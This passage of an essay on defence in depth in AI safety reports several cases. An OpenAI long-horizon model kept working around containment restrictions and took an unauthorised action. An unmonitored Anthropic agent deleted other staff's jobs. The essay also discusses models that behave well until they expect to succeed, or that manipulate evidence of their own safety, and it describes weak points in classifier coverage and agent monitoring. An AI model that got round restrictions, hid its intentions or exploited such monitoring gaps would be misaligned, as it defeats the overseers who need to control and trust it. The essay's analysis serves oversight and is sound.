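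The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes a more modest case for layers in his 2025 post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will reveal deception that the model's outward behaviour conceals. Nanda argues that it won't do so reliably, but that it is worth having as one imperfect layer among several. Adding it lowers the chance that deception gets past every layer, as long as its errors differ from those of the other layers.

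Dung and Mai think their results support this view because representation engineering fails under different conditions from the feedback methods. The support is limited, though, because they rate representation engineering as prone to early deception, which a detector is supposed to catch. They also assess it mainly as a way to change a model's behaviour, whereas Nanda is mainly concerned with detecting misbehaviour.

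### Layers against superintelligence

Nanda is pessimistic about reliable safeguards of any kind against a system far more intelligent than the people trying to contain it, and he doesn't claim that enough imperfect layers would make a superintelligence safe. A reader of his post was more hopeful, suggesting that safeguards might be like extra pieces on the human side in chess. A person can beat Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, if it starts without its queen.

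Other readers replied that a superintelligence would know and could reason about the safeguards, and that, unlike Stockfish, it could look for ways to change the rules. Readers also brought up Leela, another chess engine, which programmers trained specifically to play without its queen and which reportedly performs at the level of a strong club player or better. This counts against the hopeful view, because a program trained to play with a handicap may overcome one that would defeat an untrained program. By the end, the readers mostly agreed that a person could beat any opponent with a large enough advantage, but nobody could say how large an advantage people would need over a superintelligence.

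Some critics expect safeguards to become less effective as AI becomes more intelligent. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They argue that an AI that can carry out months of open-ended research has to pursue goals persistently, and that it would pursue them better if it didn't have to obey anyone. Safeguards have to counteract this incentive, so they must "pump harder and harder" as the AI becomes more intelligent. On this view, the underlying problem is the AI's goals, and extra layers only delay the failure.

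Raemon also reports the opposing view, that there is no sharp line between an AI that can outwit humanity and one that can't, and that people can keep making a takeover harder. The two sides are closer on moderately powerful systems. Raemon strongly disagrees with parts of the plan for controlling such systems, but finds it plausible that a careful developer could control a small number of them. He doesn't accept that the same developer could safely get long stretches of research out of thousands.

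The best argument for defence in depth may be that nobody has a better alternative. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicts that solving AI safety will take defence in depth and a lot of work on safety infrastructure before and after release, rather than a single brilliant idea. He also expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, so developers can't count on having time for AI to find such an idea first.

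Having a good reason to build layers doesn't show that they will be strong enough. Commenting on OscarD's forum post, Chris Leong objected that a line of six children in front of a tank isn't defence in depth. OscarD would much rather have one strong argument that a superintelligence is aligned, with steps that are easy to check, than many independent but fuzzier ones. He admits that such arguments are hard to find, and that even a strong one could contain a flaw nobody has noticed.

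## Does the phrase reassure too much, and what does it show about lab strategy?

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed a failure in safeguards that they had described as layered. At Anthropic, one setting disabled two layers for eleven months without anyone noticing. At OpenAI, a new model worked around restrictions that had stopped its predecessors, and the company paused use of the model.

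### Anthropic's missing classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against biological weapons went live in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed this in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

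The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging, so the slower monitoring behind the classifiers never received the conversations, and two layers failed from a common cause.

Vetting, a third layer, was also weak. Anthropic had said in its 2024 plan that vetting would compensate whenever a partner's work needed looser safeguards. In this case outside vendors did the vetting, and many of them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The main remaining safeguard was the models' training to refuse, which known jailbreaks could often get round.

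Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent through the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

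This is fairly reassuring about the outcome, with one weakness. Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed. Such a person's conversations would probably have been among the 378, and staff read only about 8% of those. The review also provides no evidence that the layers worked, since they would have had nothing to stop if nobody tried to build a weapon.

Here the layering failed through poor upkeep. The classifiers may have been as robust as Anthropic believed wherever they were running. But anyone who read the company's documents from May 2025 would have thought they covered everyone outside the company, when 50,000 people were not covered. Anthropic seems to have thought so too, since its first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low"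 to "low", and says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Mowshowitz (2026), in his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that is the right thing to worry about. He is bothered by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than got past them.

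Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the attacks it runs on, but 5% of attacks arrive by a route where it isn't running. About 6% of all attacks then get past it, and an attacker who knows the route succeeds in bypassing it every time. Red-teaming usually measures only the 1%. Anthropic has become much better at this kind of testing. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) reports that an automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human bug-bounty entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where the bounties had taken weeks or months. But a better search for prompts that fool a classifier doesn't detect attacks that arrive where the classifier isn't running.

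Anthropic also writes in the Roadmap that security "is fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", which is a useful corrective to the phrase "defence in depth". An attacker who can choose between paths will take the one with the fewest working layers, and strengthening the other paths won't stop them.

Mowshowitz's review describes other lapses of the same kind. One Anthropic employee, whose use of AI nobody was monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agents it started ran unmonitored and without the usual permission checks. Staff found out because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, says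 the company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### OpenAI's pause and rebuild

The OpenAI case is more favourable to layering. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had limited, monitored access to it. The model behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction meant to contain them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards "around defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring".

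Many safety controls judge one action at a time, but a model that works for days can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. Another check on single actions would have missed this too. OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, so it adds the kind of diversity that nuclear engineers recommend. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what it was doing. OpenAI explained what the old controls had missed and which new one was meant to catch it, which it had not done in its 2025 principles.

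OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company gives no rates, and it cautions that a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but that is a short record. By August, Mowshowitz was writing of "total failures" at OpenAI that had led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though those failures may have involved other systems.

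In this case the model got past the restrictions on what it could do, but limited access, monitoring and the ability to stop kept the problem small. These outer layers worked by letting people notice a failure and respond to it, so they could not prevent the first one. At least one unauthorised action had effects outside OpenAI. The company quickly reversed it, but outsiders had already used the result. No harm came of it. A defence of this type is adequate as long as the first failures are mild enough to learn from.

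### Why layering needs gradual progress

OpenAI calls its general method iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models and learning about safety from their use. The July account makes a good case that, because test conditions never fully match real use, a developer should start with limited access, watch for failures and fix them before expanding access.

Layering depends on this kind of learning because a developer can't calculate in advance how often each layer will fail, or how often several will fail together. Experience with one model is useful only if the next model resembles it. OpenAI's 2025 statement accordingly describes progress as continuous, with each system providing lessons for the next.

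Google DeepMind's approach paper makes a similar assumption. Because very capable AI might arrive soon, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach that developers could put into practice quickly whenever they needed it, so they concentrate on safeguards that fit current training methods. They also assume that general capability will not make large jumps without a correspondingly large increase in computing power and research effort. Progress could still be fast under this assumption, because if AI systems take over much of the research, effort could grow very quickly and a series of small steps could take only a few months.

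A jump in capability would be particularly bad for a layered system. Suppose that four independent layers each miss 10% of attempts with the current model, so that 0.01% get past all four. If each layer misses 50% with the next model, 6.25% get through. Each layer then misses five times as many attempts, and the system as a whole misses 625 times as many. This can happen even if the layers share no flaw, as long as the new model is better at getting past each of them.

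Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Mowshowitz finds this more worrying than the company does. He argues that a model that understands what it would lose by being caught has reason to behave well until it expects to succeed. Its behaviour could then change abruptly without any jump in capability, perhaps long after it became capable of causing harm. If he is right, months of good behaviour under monitoring would be weak evidence of what the model would do with a real opportunity.

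OpenAI's case provides some evidence on both sides. The model's persistence was new and the existing tests missed it, so progress was not smooth enough for the old safeguards to carry over. Still, it was smooth enough that staff caught the problem during limited use. The model was also quite open about what it was doing, at least in one of the incidents OpenAI describes, which made it much easier to catch than the kind of model Mowshowitz has in mind.

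### Sound engineering, or a reason to carry on?

By relying on layers, the companies concede that no single method is good enough. If a developer could reliably train safe models, it would have far less need to monitor them or limit who can use them.

On a charitable reading, combining imperfect safeguards is ordinary good engineering. Nobody has a dependable safety method, and a developer that waited for one would learn little about how real systems fail. OpenAI, for example, found the weaknesses in its controls because people were using the model. A less charitable reading is that the phrase presents the lack of a dependable method as a plan. If every layer may be imperfect, no single flaw is a reason to stop, and the developer can always add another layer.

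Mowshowitz leaned towards the second reading in his reply to OpenAI's principles, arguing that the case for iterative deployment is mainly commercial. The July incident suggests that he is partly right, because OpenAI learned what it needed from limited use inside the company, without selling the model to anyone. The incident supports releasing a model in stages, but it doesn't show that the last stage has to be public. A lab can learn some things from wide release that it can't learn from internal use, such as which jailbreaks thousands of strangers will come up with. But wide release also exposes the public to any problems the earlier stages missed.

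In practice, the two readings differ in whether anything happens when the layers look inadequate. A nuclear regulator can then refuse to license a plant. OpenAI did pause, but its principle of defence in depth did not require it to.

Commercial pressure also affects which layers a company builds. Dung and Mai expect developers to avoid techniques with a high safety tax, but they judge that the training methods with a low one are the most likely to fail together. Companies that choose layers for their low safety tax will therefore tend to end up with layers that are likely to fail together, even if everyone involved sincerely wants defence in depth.

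Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents that its own staff use shows signs of this. According to Mowshowitz's review, one monitor reads only a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might do something consequential. A second stage then filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. These choices are understandable, because computing power and researchers' time are expensive, but together they mean that the layer catches much less than a reader might assume from the word "monitoring".

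Another example comes from security, where the Roadmap includes a project to explore cutting Anthropic's most sensitive systems off from outside networks. Isolation would be a strong layer against theft, and a different type from most of the others. In May 2026 the company postponed the project's first phase by several months to work on broader improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built a prototype, and had put most of the effort into testing how much isolation would reduce productivity. It now plans to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon.

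Companies do sometimes accept large costs. While training a new model, Anthropic discovered that a bug was causing it to learn to misbehave. Fixing the bug largely removed the problem, but the company still restarted the training from before the error. That was a one-off expense, whereas Dung and Mai are concerned with layers that would make every later model slower or less useful than a competitor's. That disadvantage is much harder for one company to keep accepting.

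### Why Anthropic's policy no longer contains the phrase

Anthropic gives much the same account of competition to explain why it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had described version 2.2, which contained the criterion on defence in depth, as part of a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains neither the phrase "defence in depth" nor an unconditional commitment of that kind.

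| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for preventing misuse | Seven criteria, one of them defence in depth | A "strong argument" that the model does not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely |
| Who should meet it | Anthropic, whatever its competitors do | The whole industry; Anthropic expects to meet it for current risks but won't commit to doing so alone |
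| If Anthropic falls short | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Report the risk and explain the decision; a duty to delay applies only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards in place | ASL-3 protections | The same protections or stronger ones |

The safeguards themselves remain in place, and Anthropic promises to keep its classifier guards at least as robust as the first versions. The Roadmap adds that the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

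The requirement to have layers has gone. For the less advanced chemical and biological weapons, the new standard will probably call for restrictions on what the model does "and/or" ways of detecting misuse quickly, with a strong case that attackers can't reliably get round them. One very good safeguard could satisfy that. The standard for misalignment is closer to defence in depth than anything in the old criterion, which covered only misuse. Anthropic expects a developer to need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, evidence that the model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to try. For the most capable models, Anthropic also warns that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence for their own safety. Such manipulation would be a serious common cause of failure, because it could make every layer look sound at once.

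Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", so it prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue. In principle this could be an improvement, because a company could meet the old criterion by listing four measures, whereas to argue its case well it would have to explain why those measures wouldn't fail together. The second reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developer would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

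Anthropic still has two commitments to delay, one that applies if it has a clear lead and another that applies if all its competitors at the frontier can make strong safety arguments of their own. Both cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic says its models had not reached that point in August.

Critics reply that a standard made of arguments is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who assess them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. Mowshowitz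 similarly found the August report's arguments on misalignment weaker than he had expected, and after reading them he was slightly less confident that the risk was low.

Under the new policy, a weak argument need not delay a model's release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Risk Reports appear every three to six months, on a schedule not tied to model releases. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers it an advantage that the reports don't block releases.

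The thresholds can also change. One used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said in August that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new definition. Mowshowitz accepts that companies will sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but he would still like them to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". He adds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release seem good so far.

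Anthropic's most recent decision fits neither side's account very well. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, where he described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Critics of the new policy might not have expected Anthropic to hold back after it had stopped promising to. Anthropic also paused alone, although it had justified rewriting the policy by the danger of one company pausing while the others carried on.

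The two positions are not quite contradictory, because pausing releases is different from pausing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". For now he wants to slow down, and he proposes legislation that would regulate the pace for everyone. Such a law would also make the safety tax less of a competitive problem, since a company's rivals would have to bear it too.
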